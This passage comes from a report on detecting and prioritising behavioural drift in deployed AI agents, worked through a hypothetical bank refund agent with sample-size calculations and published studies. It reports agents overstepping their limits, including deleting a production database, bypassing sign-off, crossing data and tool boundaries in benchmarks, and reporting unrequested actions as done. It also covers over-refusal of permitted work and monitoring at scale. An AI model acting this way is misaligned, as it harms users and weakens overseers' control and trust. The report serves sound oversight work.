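Here d is the net fall in accuracy and q is the share of disputes that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If 5% of disputes went from right to wrong and none went the other way, about 150 disputes are enough. If 12% got worse and 7% got better, the net fall is still 5 points, but the bank needs about 590. Even an unchanged agent gets some disputes right on one run and wrong on the next, so 150 is a best case.

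Both formulas assume that the tasks are independent. Reworded versions of the same task are not, so they add less information than new tasks would. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that using several paraphrases of each question could triple the variance of a comparison. At worst, 680 tasks made this way would provide only as much information as about 230 independent ones.

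### Rare breaches

The agent exceeds its refund limit in 4 of 10,000 disputes. The chance that a 500-task test contains at least one such breach is

1 − 0.9996⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

so the bank would miss the problem more than four times in five. It needs about 7,500 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing even one breach.

The payment log already records every excess refund. Tests matter more for breaches that leave no clear trace, such as reading private data without a good reason. The bank can run far fewer tests if it limits them to situations where a breach is possible. If only 200 disputes a day involve more than €100, the agent breaks the rule in 2% of them, and about 150 tests on such disputes give a 95% chance of catching at least one breach.

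The rarity of breaches also casts doubt on the baseline. The bank believes that the approved version made no excess refunds, but if this belief rests on a 500-task test, the true rate could have been as high as 60 a day, since

0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The agent might then have been making the four refunds a day all along. The bank would need to contain them just as quickly, but an engineer who assumed drift could spend days looking for a change that never happened. The bank should search the payment log from the weeks just after approval before calling the refunds drift.

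An operator that tolerates a few breaches needs a lot of data to show that they have become more common. Detecting a rise from four a day to eight takes almost 59,000 disputes in each sample, or about six days of the bank's traffic. Kaplan makes a similar calculation for published tests of model safety, which often report rates below 1%. Distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

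### Longer replies

Suppose the average reply has grown from 80 words to 120, and individual replies typically differ from the average by 40 words (the standard deviation). The number of replies needed in each sample is

n = 2 × 7.84 × (40 ÷ 40)² ≈ 16

Style poses the opposite problem to breaches, because the bank can measure the length of every reply automatically, and with 10,000 replies a day even a two-word change in the average is statistically significant. A length alarm therefore needs a minimum size of change as well as a significance test. The thresholds in the table are illustrative.

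| | Excess refunds | Fall in accuracy | Longer replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Every payment | Results on a fixed test set | Length and layout of every reply |
| Evidence needed | About 7,500 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing one | 680 tasks in each sample, or fewer if both versions do the same ones | 16 replies in each sample |
| When to raise an alarm | At any unapproved refund above €100 | When the score leaves the baseline's normal spread and a repeat confirms it | When average length changes by 20% and stays there for three days |
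| Likeliest mistake | Missing breaches that the log doesn't record | Missing a small fall | Raising alarms about trivial changes |

### One false alarm a day

Monitoring more things makes it more likely that one of them will look wrong by chance. Suppose the bank tracks 20 independent measures and tests each one daily at the 5% level. Even if nothing has changed, it can expect

20 × 0.05 = 1

false alarm a day on average, and there is a 64% chance of at least one on any given day. In practice the measures overlap, since longer replies also cost more and take longer to write. The average stays at one a day, but the false alarms tend to arrive in clusters, which makes them look more convincing.

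The bank could make each test stricter. A threshold of 0.25% per measure would cut false alarms to one every 20 days, but each sample would then need about 1,300 tasks instead of 680 to detect the fall in accuracy.

It could also keep the 5% threshold and wait until the same measure fails two days in a row on fresh samples. This also cuts false alarms to about one every 20 days. But the extra day allows 500 more wrong answers, and if each test has an 80% chance of detecting the fall, both will detect it only 64% of the time. For accuracy, rerunning the test set immediately is probably better than waiting a day.

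Unapproved refunds shouldn't go through any of this, because the log covers every payment and there is no sampling error.

### Comparing an unchanged agent with itself

The formulas describe ideal randomness, and a real agent may vary more. The bank can measure its actual variation by running the approved version twice on the same test set. Any gap between the two runs is ordinary variation, because the agent hasn't changed. Twenty such pairs would give the bank a fair idea of how large the gap usually gets, and a new version has to differ from the approved one by more than that to count as drift.

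Nicholson's experiments with repeated prompts, published in January 2026, also included prompts with small changes, such as synonyms. At temperature zero, these changes raised the number of distinct answers from 24% of runs to 57% for gpt-4o-mini, and from 9% to 27% for llama3.1-8b. So if the bank redesigns its complaint form and customers start to phrase their disputes differently, the agent's replies may look less consistent even though nobody has changed the agent. The baseline should therefore include several phrasings of the same dispute, although they don't count as independent tasks.

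An agent's decisions can vary between runs, as well as its wording. Kaplan notes that when Chen and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over time, they also reran the same versions and found that the answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. If the bank's agent were similar, a few per cent of its decisions would change on every rerun.

The D statistic from *RADE*, the share of requests for which two versions choose different outcomes, does not account for run-to-run variation. Suppose 10% of the bank's disputes are borderline, and the agent refunds or refuses each of these at random with equal probability. Two runs of the same version will disagree on about half of them, so D will be about 5% even when nothing has changed.

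D can also stay the same when something has. If the old version refunds a borderline dispute with probability p and the new one with probability r, they disagree with probability

p(1 − r) + r(1 − p)

When p is 0.5, this equals 0.5 for any r. If the new version refunded only 30% of borderline disputes, D would still be 5%, even though the agent would refuse 200 more customers a day. The bank should therefore also compare the total number of refunds, refusals and referrals to staff. It could list "unapproved refund above €100" as a separate outcome from ordinary refunds, but four such refunds in 10,000 disputes would add at most 0.04 percentage points to D.

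### An instrument for detecting changes in disposition

Kaplan's October 2026 paper applies these ideas to a model's "disposition", its stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests and accepting human oversight. A change in disposition is closest to policy drift. One set of questions tests whether a model turns down access or resources that its task doesn't require. The bank's agent would lose this sort of restraint if it began reading a year of transactions to settle a €5 fee.

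Kaplan wrote 30 questions for each of two dispositions and had a model paraphrase each question six ways. For a third disposition, Kaplan used 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. Another language model labelled the responses. To produce drift of known strength, Kaplan trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all.

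Kaplan had each of 40 versions answer every question twice. On questions about access and resources, a version's two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant for two of the 40 versions, which is the number expected by chance at a 5% threshold.

The smallest drift the instrument could reliably detect on these questions was about 3 points when a model gave acceptable answers 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points when it was less consistent. On the harmful requests, the smallest detectable drift was 11 to 23 points. Most of the noise came from the models and very little from the labelling, so adding questions improves precision more than finding a better judge. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

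Harmful training changed both models, but the change in Qwen barely showed when it reasoned step by step before answering. After training in which 75% of the answers were harmful, Qwen's score with reasoning on was only 1.2 points lower than after training on correct answers alone, well within the noise. With reasoning off, it scored 30 points lower. About 256 tokens of reasoning masked roughly four-fifths of the drift. A bank that tests its agent with reasoning on and later shortens the reasoning to save time could therefore release drift that its tests did not detect.

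An overall score can hide drift. In a preliminary run that combined scores for seven dispositions, the total fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the score for restraint about access and resources fell by about 18 points.

Kaplan found that an unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so a bank that rents its model and can't choose the server should spread its baseline runs over several days. Kaplan also reports every finding of no change with a limit on how large a change could have gone undetected. "No fall larger than three points" is more useful on a ticket than "no drift", because a reader can see what the test might have missed.

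It is unclear how far the results carry over to deployed agents. Both models are small, the drift came from deliberate training, and the models answered questions in a chat, with no tools to misuse. Kaplan didn't test provider updates.

### ChatGPT-5 in August and October

A provider's update can change behaviour so much that fine statistics aren't needed to detect it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compares two tests of ChatGPT-5 run two months apart under the same model name. In both, another model played a trusting user who drifts towards delusions or conspiracy theories. The 20-turn conversations began with the same 14 opening messages. GPT-5 judged them by counting negative behaviours, such as flattery and treating a delusion as true, and positive ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

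In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, but in October the ratio was roughly reversed. Two research assistants who also graded the October conversations found only about 2.6 times as much positive behaviour as negative.

Fourteen conversations is a small sample, but the result is convincing because ChatGPT-4o, tested the same way on both occasions, scored about the same each time. If a change in the method had caused the reversal, it would probably have affected both models. The most likely explanation is a model update, because "gpt-5-chat-latest" is an alias for ChatGPT's current version. The bank could copy this design by running a second, stable model on the same tests as its agent.

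A model's behaviour can also vary with how it is accessed. The research assistants judged that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the programming interface as on ChatGPT's own website. If the bank tested its agent through one route at approval and another today, it could easily mistake the difference for drift.

Large changes can also be improvements. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested three announced versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro released between March and June 2025. The latest version tried to persuade people to commit physical violence about 50 percentage points less often than the earlier ones. A few dozen tests would reveal a change of that size.

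### When a model judge prefers the new style

The classes of drift are harder to tell apart when a model judge scores the replies, because a change in style can alter the quality score. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five model judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and similar formatting. Four strongly preferred the formatted version, while the fifth, GPT-4o, was close to neutral. On 30 of the pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73–97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

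Thirty pairs and two people are too few to establish how much formatting helps readers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which rich formatting swayed human judges too. It also describes how model judges tend to favour longer answers, even less accurate ones. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) warns that a judge may also confuse a polite tone with quality.

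For the bank, this could hide the fall in accuracy completely. Suppose the judge approves every correct answer, and also approves 20% of wrong answers when they are short and 50% when they are long. The approved version would score

90% + 0.20 × 10% = 92%

and the current version, with its longer replies, would score

85% + 0.50 × 15% = 92.5%

The agent gives 500 more wrong answers a day and its score goes up.

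There is good reason to keep the same judge throughout a comparison, since Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out if they are the same before and after the change. But a bias towards long replies doesn't cancel when the replies have become longer, so Kaplan's conclusion that biases don't matter much for detecting drift fails when a bank needs to separate style from capability.

The safest solution is to use the judge only for what a program can't check. The bank can compare the amount refunded with the amount the fee rules allow without reading the reply. Where it needs a judge, it can have someone rewrite 100 old replies in the new style, keeping the decisions the same, and see whether the scores change. It should also keep the original replies so that it can score old and new ones together if the judge has changed.

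### Claude Code in March 2026

Anthropic had far more data than the bank, but its staff still struggled to tell drift from ordinary complaints. Two changes to Claude Code in March 2026, before the April word limit, had made the agent worse in different ways.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level from high to medium because the agent sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits, and Anthropic accepted the trade-off and told users about it. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. Its tests had detected the decline, but it had misjudged how much users would mind.

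The change of 26 March introduced a bug that the tests missed. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the agent's older reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, it deleted that reasoning again on every later turn. The agent kept working but gradually lost track of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug 15 days later, on 10 April.

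Reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated tests, and staff's own use of the product had all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and tests rarely imitate those. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

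Staff had been investigating complaints since early March, but at first could not easily distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. The changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together the complaints looked like a vague, uneven decline rather than a single fault.

An average can hide a serious fault. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions the bug affected, but if it affected 5% and cut the success rate in those sessions from 90% to 60%, the overall rate would fall only to 88.5%. Detecting that drop would take about 6,700 sessions in each sample, whereas detecting the drop in resumed sessions alone would take 29.

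The bank should therefore test some groups of disputes separately, but each extra group adds false alarms. It seems best to choose a few groups in advance, based on differences in how the agent runs, such as resumed conversations, very long ones and those using a new prompt. Dividing disputes by every customer characteristic until something looks significant would mostly find noise.

Measures such as cost per session can also help. Anthropic believes the same bug caused separate complaints that usage limits ran out too fast, because the deletions stopped the system from reusing text it had already processed. A rise in cost per session might have pointed to resumed sessions sooner than the complaints about quality did. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public.

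### What security teams count as normal

Many companies have not yet defined normal behaviour for their agents. In a survey by Abnormal AI, which sells software for detecting unusual behaviour, 46% of security professionals said they were "not at all effective" at establishing what is normal for an AI agent. IT Brew reports that the survey covered 525 people at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, and that 43.6% had difficulty defining normal agent behaviour.

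The answers are divided, with very few in between. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports that about two in five respondents called their organisations very or extremely effective at the same task. IT Brew also reports that 87% said their behavioural baselines were mostly or fully in operation, but that figure includes baselines for people and systems of all kinds. Only about half of respondents kept baselines for agents.

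These are self-assessments, collected by a company that benefits if customers feel unprepared. The survey also concerns security, so a team that scores itself highly may be good at spotting a strange login but not know whether its agent's answers have got worse. Still, the obstacles respondents cited most often, false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity, sound plausible. Patricia Titus, a security chief at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that companies often lack a good inventory of their agents, and they can't record a baseline for an agent they don't know about.

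### Would two people choose the same class?

Even when everyone agrees that an agent has changed, two engineers may disagree about whether the change is one of policy, capability or style. Raw agreement between them can be misleading. If both call 90% of changes style and the rest capability, they will agree 82% of the time by chance. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

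which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Engineers who agreed on 90% of these changes would have a kappa of only 0.44.

Some indirect evidence comes from Kirgis and colleagues, whose two graders, both research assistants, agreed with a kappa of 0.42 across all eight behaviours. Kappa was 0.73 for whether ChatGPT had suggested outside help, but only 0.20 for flattery and 0.13 for harmful advice. The graders often labelled the same passage differently, with one calling it harmful advice and the other reinforcement of a delusion. Kirgis and colleagues expect more training and fewer overlapping categories to improve agreement.

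If drift is similar, engineers will agree about an unapproved refund, because it is easy to see in a log, but disagree about whether an agent has become too accommodating. The engineer who checked 20 of Bajaj's failure classes agreed with all of them, but those classes describe which part of a system failed, which investigators had often already established. The engineer on duty has much less information.

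A direct test would use Kaplan's method of creating changes of known strength. Researchers could plant policy, capability, style and mixed changes in some copies of an agent and leave other copies unchanged. Engineers would label each copy without knowing which is which, first from the information available at the start of an incident and again after seeing the test results. The study should report how often they chose the right class, agreed with each other, and mistook a policy change for a style change, since that last mistake would leave a breach unaddressed until the next release. If engineers are right about 80% of the time, measuring their accuracy to within five percentage points takes about 250 cases.

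## Does every policy breach deserve the highest priority?

Once an engineer correctly labels a change as policy drift, the class-based scheme starts it at P1, however small the breach. Defenders of this rule argue that any breach means a safeguard has failed, so someone should always investigate. Critics reply that agents break rules very often and most breaches matter little, so a team that treats them all alike will miss the few serious ones.

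### The case for always calling someone

Some breaches do their damage before anyone can respond. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted the production database and every backup in about nine seconds while doing a routine task for the company PocketOS. It used an access token that was meant for managing web domains but also allowed it to delete data. A 15-minute response time would not have helped, and the team could have prevented the loss only by acting on an earlier warning, such as a smaller breach, if there was one.

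Some policy breaches cause harm. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the two-person sign-off for production changes and took an AWS service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. According to Wang and colleagues, this was at least the second such disruption within months, and the company tightened its review requirements only afterwards.

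A low breach rate can also rise suddenly. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one of the small models tested, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, went from 84 violations to 813 in 1,536 cases when it was shown a single correct precedent. Most of the models that the researchers questioned judged the forbidden action to be allowed, so they had not knowingly broken the rule. At the bank, a manager might properly approve a €130 refund early in a conversation, and the agent might then pay the next refund without asking for approval.

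### The case against

Agents overstep often enough that giving every breach the highest priority could produce an unmanageable number of calls. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, and counted the runs in which the agent did something unauthorised. Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, the rate was 5.4–27.7% for three agents that act freely by default, and 0.2–4.5% for OpenHands, which asks before continuing. *SNARE* (2026) found such behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. Both sets of scenarios were designed to reveal overstepping, so ordinary rates are probably lower.

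Writing the rule down reduces breaches but does not reliably prevent them. Claude Code's breach rate was zero when Qu and colleagues told it exactly what it was allowed to touch, and 17.1% when they did not. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), putting the policy in the prompt reduced violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7% (122 of 300). The remaining violations were concentrated in cases where the deciding facts, such as a hidden restriction on who may read a document, did not appear in what the agent was sending.

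Most oversteps are also minor. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had a model judge rate coding agents' overeagerness from 1 to 10. About seven in ten runs got the lowest score, and a small group of worse runs raised the average.

Techzine reports that Codenotary, which sells software for monitoring agents, monitors more than three million agent interactions a day, and that about 7% of them, or around 210,000, trigger a detection. The vendor's figure counts alerts rather than harm. It includes operational oddities such as repeated retries and heavy token use, and Codenotary gives no false-alarm rate. At a 7% detection rate, the bank would get 700 alerts a day, which would take about 58 hours to check at five minutes each.

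In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) expect agent monitoring to repeat the problems of security centres, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff report burnout. Reviewing an agent's decision can also be slow. If an agent that signs up new bank customers turns someone away, the reviewer needs expertise in the subject as well as in sorting alerts to judge whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring agents more closely where the stakes are higher.

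A narrower definition of what matters can reduce the number of alerts. According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI reported in March 2026 that tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents had produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level.

### A benchmark of 648 temptations

The most detailed evidence on breaches without an attacker comes from the authorization-drift benchmark that Cao and colleagues published in November 2026. Its 648 tasks cover seven areas of work, including finance, security and office administration, and each task has a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. The researchers tested 13 models and recorded 25,207 runs. They distinguish four boundaries that an agent can cross, and a single run may cross several. The bank examples in the table are illustrative.

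| Boundary | How an agent crosses it | Example at the bank | Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Reads more than the task allows | Opens a year of transactions to settle a €5 fee | 45% |
| Tool | Uses a tool beyond its permitted purpose | Uses the payment tool to change a card limit | 14% |
| Scope | Acts on people or things outside the request | Refunds a relative's account as well | 13% |
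| Time | Carries on after the task should have ended | Schedules a monthly check of the account | 15% |

Agents tended to collect too much data early in a run, while the other breaches came later. In one task, a user asks the agent to create a poll to schedule a meeting, close it after four people have voted, and report the winning time. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this but also sent calendar invitations and saved a summary, because the polling service's output suggested that these steps were still outstanding. It then listed both as completed work. Nobody had told it not to send invitations, but a careful assistant would have checked before writing to other people in the user's name.

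The next table gives the results for all 13 models. Recurrence is the share of runs with a breach, counting only tasks where the model overstepped at least once in four attempts.

| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with a breach | Completed without a breach | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 93% | 61% | 37% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 57% | 40% | 86% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 92% | 55% | 42% | 84% |
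| Qwen3.5-9B | 91% | 47% | 50% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90% | 45% | 51% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 92% | 43% | 53% | 77% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 71% | 39% | 43% | 68% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 83% | 32% | 55% | 66% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81% | 25% | 62% | 62% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 83% | 24% | 63% | 67% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 17% | 53% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 12% | 34% | 57% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27% | 3% | 25% | 43% |

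Models that completed more tasks also had higher breach rates, with a correlation of 0.86, but this doesn't show that capability causes breaches. Five of the 13 models are versions of Qwen, so they aren't independent evidence, and the six models that completed at least 90% of tasks had breach rates from 43% to 61%. After allowing for model family and area of work, Cao and colleagues found that breaches were hardly more likely in runs where the agent finished its task than in runs where it failed. Still, the bank shouldn't assume that a more capable model will follow its rules better.

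The agents rarely needed to break the rules. At least one run succeeded without a breach on 86% of the tasks analysed, and every successful run contained one on only 5%. The high breach rates come partly from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task passed their automatic check only if at least two of eight trial runs overstepped, and a person reviewed tasks that kept failing the check. A separate audit of 20 tasks found a fully workable permitted route in only 14. The detection method could also miss breaches, because it looks only for forbidden actions the researchers listed in advance.

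### When the same task is run again

The recurrence figures may be more useful to the engineer on duty than the breach rates. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 had faced the same 57% risk on every task, chance alone would have given a recurrence of

0.57 ÷ (1 − 0.43⁴) ≈ 59%

The actual figure was 86%. Claude overstepped almost every time on some tasks and never on about a third of the tasks, so whether it overstepped depended heavily on the situation.

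The bank's agent exceeds its limit in four of the 200 daily disputes that involve more than €100. Each of the 200 could carry a 2% risk of a breach, or a breach could be very likely in a few disputes of a particular kind. An engineer can find out which by replaying one of the four disputes ten times in a test copy that can't pay anyone. If the risk is 2%, there is an 82% chance that none of the ten replays will breach the limit. If the risk for that kind of dispute is 86%, eight or nine replays should breach it.

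If the breach recurs, the engineer can look for what the four disputes have in common, such as being long enough for a summary to drop the limit. The bank can estimate its exposure from the number of similar disputes. If a change in card fees brought in 50 such disputes tomorrow, the bank should expect about 43 excess refunds instead of four. A breach that recurs is therefore a stronger reason to act quickly, although it is easier to diagnose. One that doesn't recur could still happen in any of the 200 disputes.

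### What 695 incidents can't show

Like the benchmark, collections of incidents can't show how often breaches cause harm in ordinary use. In a study also from November 2026, Wang and colleagues searched two public databases of AI incidents and kept 695 cases from the past decade in which an agent failed the people using or encountering it. They sorted these cases into 12 kinds of failure, and a case could belong to several.

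The study found "accumulated behavioral drift" in 56 incidents, or 8%. In 43 of these, a person took part in each step, and in the other 13 the agent worked largely alone. One of the 13 was a Claude agent that ran an office vending business. Over three weeks, customers persuaded it to set prices to zero, give away stock and buy a live fish, until the business went broke. In a larger group of 261 incidents, the agent went beyond what the user thought they had delegated. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

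We can't conclude that 8% of agents drift, because nobody knows how many agents ran without an incident. We also can't conclude that overstepping is nearly five times as common as drift, because journalists are more likely to report a deleted database than a slow decline, and failures that a company catches internally rarely become public. The search probably missed about 230 cases, since 23 of the 280 records the researchers rechecked, out of 2,775 they had set aside, belonged in the collection. They also measured drift against an agent's intended role or the user's current wishes, rather than an approved baseline.

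The collection is better evidence of what can go wrong. In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and in 54 of these the agent was working largely alone. This supports the argument for limits that take effect before a person can intervene.

### What separates one breach from another

Priority should depend first on whether the agent broke a hard limit or a preference, because a company's rulebook usually contains both. The €100 limit protects money and specifies who may approve an exception. A request to apologise in the first sentence is a preference, and breaking it doesn't justify waking anyone. The difference isn't always obvious. A person who checked some of the model judge's verdicts for Lim and Neo disagreed with the judge about agents that had been asked only a question but had also edited comments or documentation. The person considered these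 edits immaterial, although the written definition counted them. The bank should mark each rule as a limit or a preference before it starts counting breaches, since changing the threshold later would change the breach rate even if the agent stayed the same.

A blocked attempt usually deserves a lower priority than a completed breach. If the payment tool rejects a €130 refund, the agent has ignored its instructions but another safeguard has stopped the refund. A person's approval is weaker protection. In one part of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people wrote their own rules for when an agent had to ask before acting. Users had approved 133 of the 148 actions agents carried out that went too far. If the bank's staff approve every large refund without looking, no breaches will appear in the log, so someone should recheck a sample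 of approvals.

Similar actions can also differ in whether anyone can undo them. In one scenario from Qu and colleagues, an agent asked to tidy a folder may delete a temporary file, which nobody will miss, or an old settings file that holds the only copy of a live system's passwords. Some actions affect people who have never used the agent. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list while testing what the booking system allowed, and then couldn't restore the person's place.

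Finally, the bank has to consider whether it has seen one breach or a change in the breach rate. A single irreversible breach can justify P1 even though one event isn't drift. For small, reversible breaches, the rate matters more, and a short test may not reveal it. The priorities below are illustrative.

| What the bank's agent does | Limit or preference | Completed? | Can the bank undo it? | Priority |
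|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends one customer's account history to another, once | Limit | Yes | No | P1 |
| Makes four refunds a day above €100, with no block in the payment tool | Limit | Yes | Mostly | P1 |
| Reads a year of transactions to settle small fees | Unclear until the rule's owner decides | Yes | No, but the data stays in the bank | P2 |
| Attempts four refunds a day above €100, which the tool rejects | Limit | No | Nothing to undo | P3 |
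| Leaves out the apology | Preference | Yes | Yes | P4 |

### An agent that refuses too much

An agent can also refuse what the rules allow. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) counts a refusal as correct if the policy prohibits the action. If the policy permits the action, refusing it or adding restrictions that seriously get in the way counts as over-refusal. Among 13 models, over-refusal rates ranged from 7% to 33%, and rates of unsafe completion, in which the agent did something prohibited, ranged from 2% to 58%.

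GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rates of both over-refusal and unsafe completion, and Mistral Large 3 had the highest of both, so some models are better at telling permitted requests from prohibited ones. Claude Opus 4.6 showed some of the trade-off expected of a cautious model, with 17% over-refusal and 4% unsafe completion. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites earlier work on chatbots in which safer models did refuse harmless prompts more often. It treats excessive refusal as a problem as serious as unsafe completion, and measures both together.

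Over-refusal can grow during a conversation. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused no legitimate tasks at first, but refused 14.8% of them after 20 earlier refusals in the conversation. Qwen3-30B-A3B's rate rose only to 0.8%. If a bank's agent remembers earlier disputes, a run of correctly refused claims might therefore make the agent refuse valid ones.

Suppose 6,000 of the bank's daily disputes deserve a refund, averaging €12, and the agent starts to refuse 5% of them. Then 300 customers a day lose a total of €3,600, thirty times the cost of the excess refunds. The agent hasn't done anything forbidden, so this counts as capability drift and starts at P2. It is also harder to notice, because the payment log doesn't record refused refunds.

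Fixing policy drift can also stop an agent from completing valid tasks. When Cao and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with software that separates planning from execution, its breach rate fell from 61% to 8%, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 93% to 24%. If the bank adds a stern warning about the refund limit to the agent's prompt, it should also test valid refunds of €90 to €100 before closing the ticket, because the agent may have stopped paying them.

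### The bank's four breaches

Before containment, the four excess refunds a day deserve P1. They break a hard limit that nothing else enforces, the payments go through, and the rate has risen from zero. The bank could recover the money, but asking a customer to return €30 that it paid by mistake might cost more than €30 in staff time.

Once the payment tool enforces the limit and the breach has dropped to P3, the bank can watch the daily count of attempts instead of calling someone for each one. If attempts arrive at random at an average of four a day, there will be ten or more on about 0.8% of days, or roughly once every four months. Ten attempts in a day would therefore be a reasonable threshold for calling the engineer. If even one unapproved refund of €101 goes through, the priority should return to P1 immediately, because the payment tool has failed as well.

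This rule reserves P1 for breaches of hard limits that have no working backstop and for harm that nobody can undo, so not every breach requires calling someone. It depends on an accurate record of which limits the tools enforce. If the engineer can't find out within a few minutes whether a backstop exists, it is safer to assume that it doesn't.

### Do small breaches come before large ones?

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often a minor breach is a warning of a major one. The bank can work out how high that share must be for a call to be worthwhile:

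break-even share = cost of a call ÷ loss that the call would prevent

If a night call costs €200 and would prevent a loss of €50,000, the bank should make it when more than one minor breach in 250 leads to such a loss. This favours calling someone for real breaches, even if nearly all turn out to be harmless. It doesn't justify a call for every alert, because fewer than one alert in 250 leads to such a loss. At that rate, the bank's 700 daily alerts would lead to losses of about €140,000 a day, which it would certainly have noticed. This calculation also leaves out alert fatigue.

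Nobody appears to have measured this share for deployed agents. The closest evidence is how often different kinds of breach occurred together in the runs that Cao and colleagues recorded. Reading too much data, which usually came early, had correlations of only 0.11–0.15 with the other three kinds, so it only weakly predicted what the agent would do later in the same run. The tasks in these runs were artificial, however, and the four kinds of breach aren't ranked by severity.

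A better study would follow deployed agents for, say, 90 days after a first minor breach and compare them with similar agents that had none. Staff would have to record separately how far each breach went beyond the rule and how much harm it did, as Lim and Neo do, because a large overstep can be harmless and a small one disastrous. If 2% of the first group and 0.5% of the second went on to have a major breach, the study would need about 860 agents in each group. That is far more than one bank has, but a monitoring company or a large provider might have enough.

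Quick repairs would complicate the results, since a fault fixed within the hour has little chance to get worse. The operators could deal with this by choosing at random which minor breaches get an immediate call and which wait until the next working day. They should do so only where a tool already caps the possible loss.

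## Who outside the team must be told, and how soon?

The bank can decide for itself which minor breaches wait until the next working day, unless an outsider is losing money or privacy, only an outsider can stop the fault, or a law sets a deadline for reporting it. Any of these conditions can apply to a problem with a low internal priority, so each ticket needs one deadline for the repair and another for telling people outside the team.

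### Saving the record first

Before anyone restores a prompt or writes to a regulator, the engineer on duty should save a record of what the agent did, because almost every repair changes the evidence. SC Media lists six things to keep. For a €130 refund, they would be:

- the system prompt, the customer's messages and the fee schedule the agent retrieved
- the tools the agent could use that day
- every tool call in order, with the amounts and the replies
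- the permissions the agent acted under, and any approval by a person
- the agent's answer, the payment, and whatever other programs did as a result
- the versions of the model, prompt, code and search index

The log of tool calls should show the information available to the agent at each step, the action it chose and the result. SC Media advises against planning to collect the model's internal reasoning, because most systems don't reveal it. Some provide summaries, but nobody has verified that these match what the model computed.

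The bank also has to keep these records long enough to investigate problems it discovers late. In the Medicare case described below, OpenAI took about 54 days to notice what its agent had done, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would no longer have had the logs of the incident. The EU AI Act will require companies that use high-risk AI systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

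Under Article 73 of the same law, a provider investigating a serious incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is another reason to contain a fault at the payment tool, since doing so leaves the agent unchanged.

### Working outwards

If the engineer's checks point to the model, the bank should tell the model provider the same day. The provider needs the model's exact name, the times of the fault, and a few requests that reproduce it, with customers' details removed. DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act for financial firms, requires contracts with technology suppliers to oblige them to help during an incident, either free or at a price agreed beforehand. The bank still answers to its regulator even if the provider caused the fault.

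Business customers come next. Suppose the bank also runs its refund agent for a smaller lender. The lender has its own customers and reporting deadlines, and it can't meet those deadlines if it doesn't know about the problem. The bank should tell the lender as soon as it confirms that the fault affects the lender's disputes, even if it hasn't found the cause.

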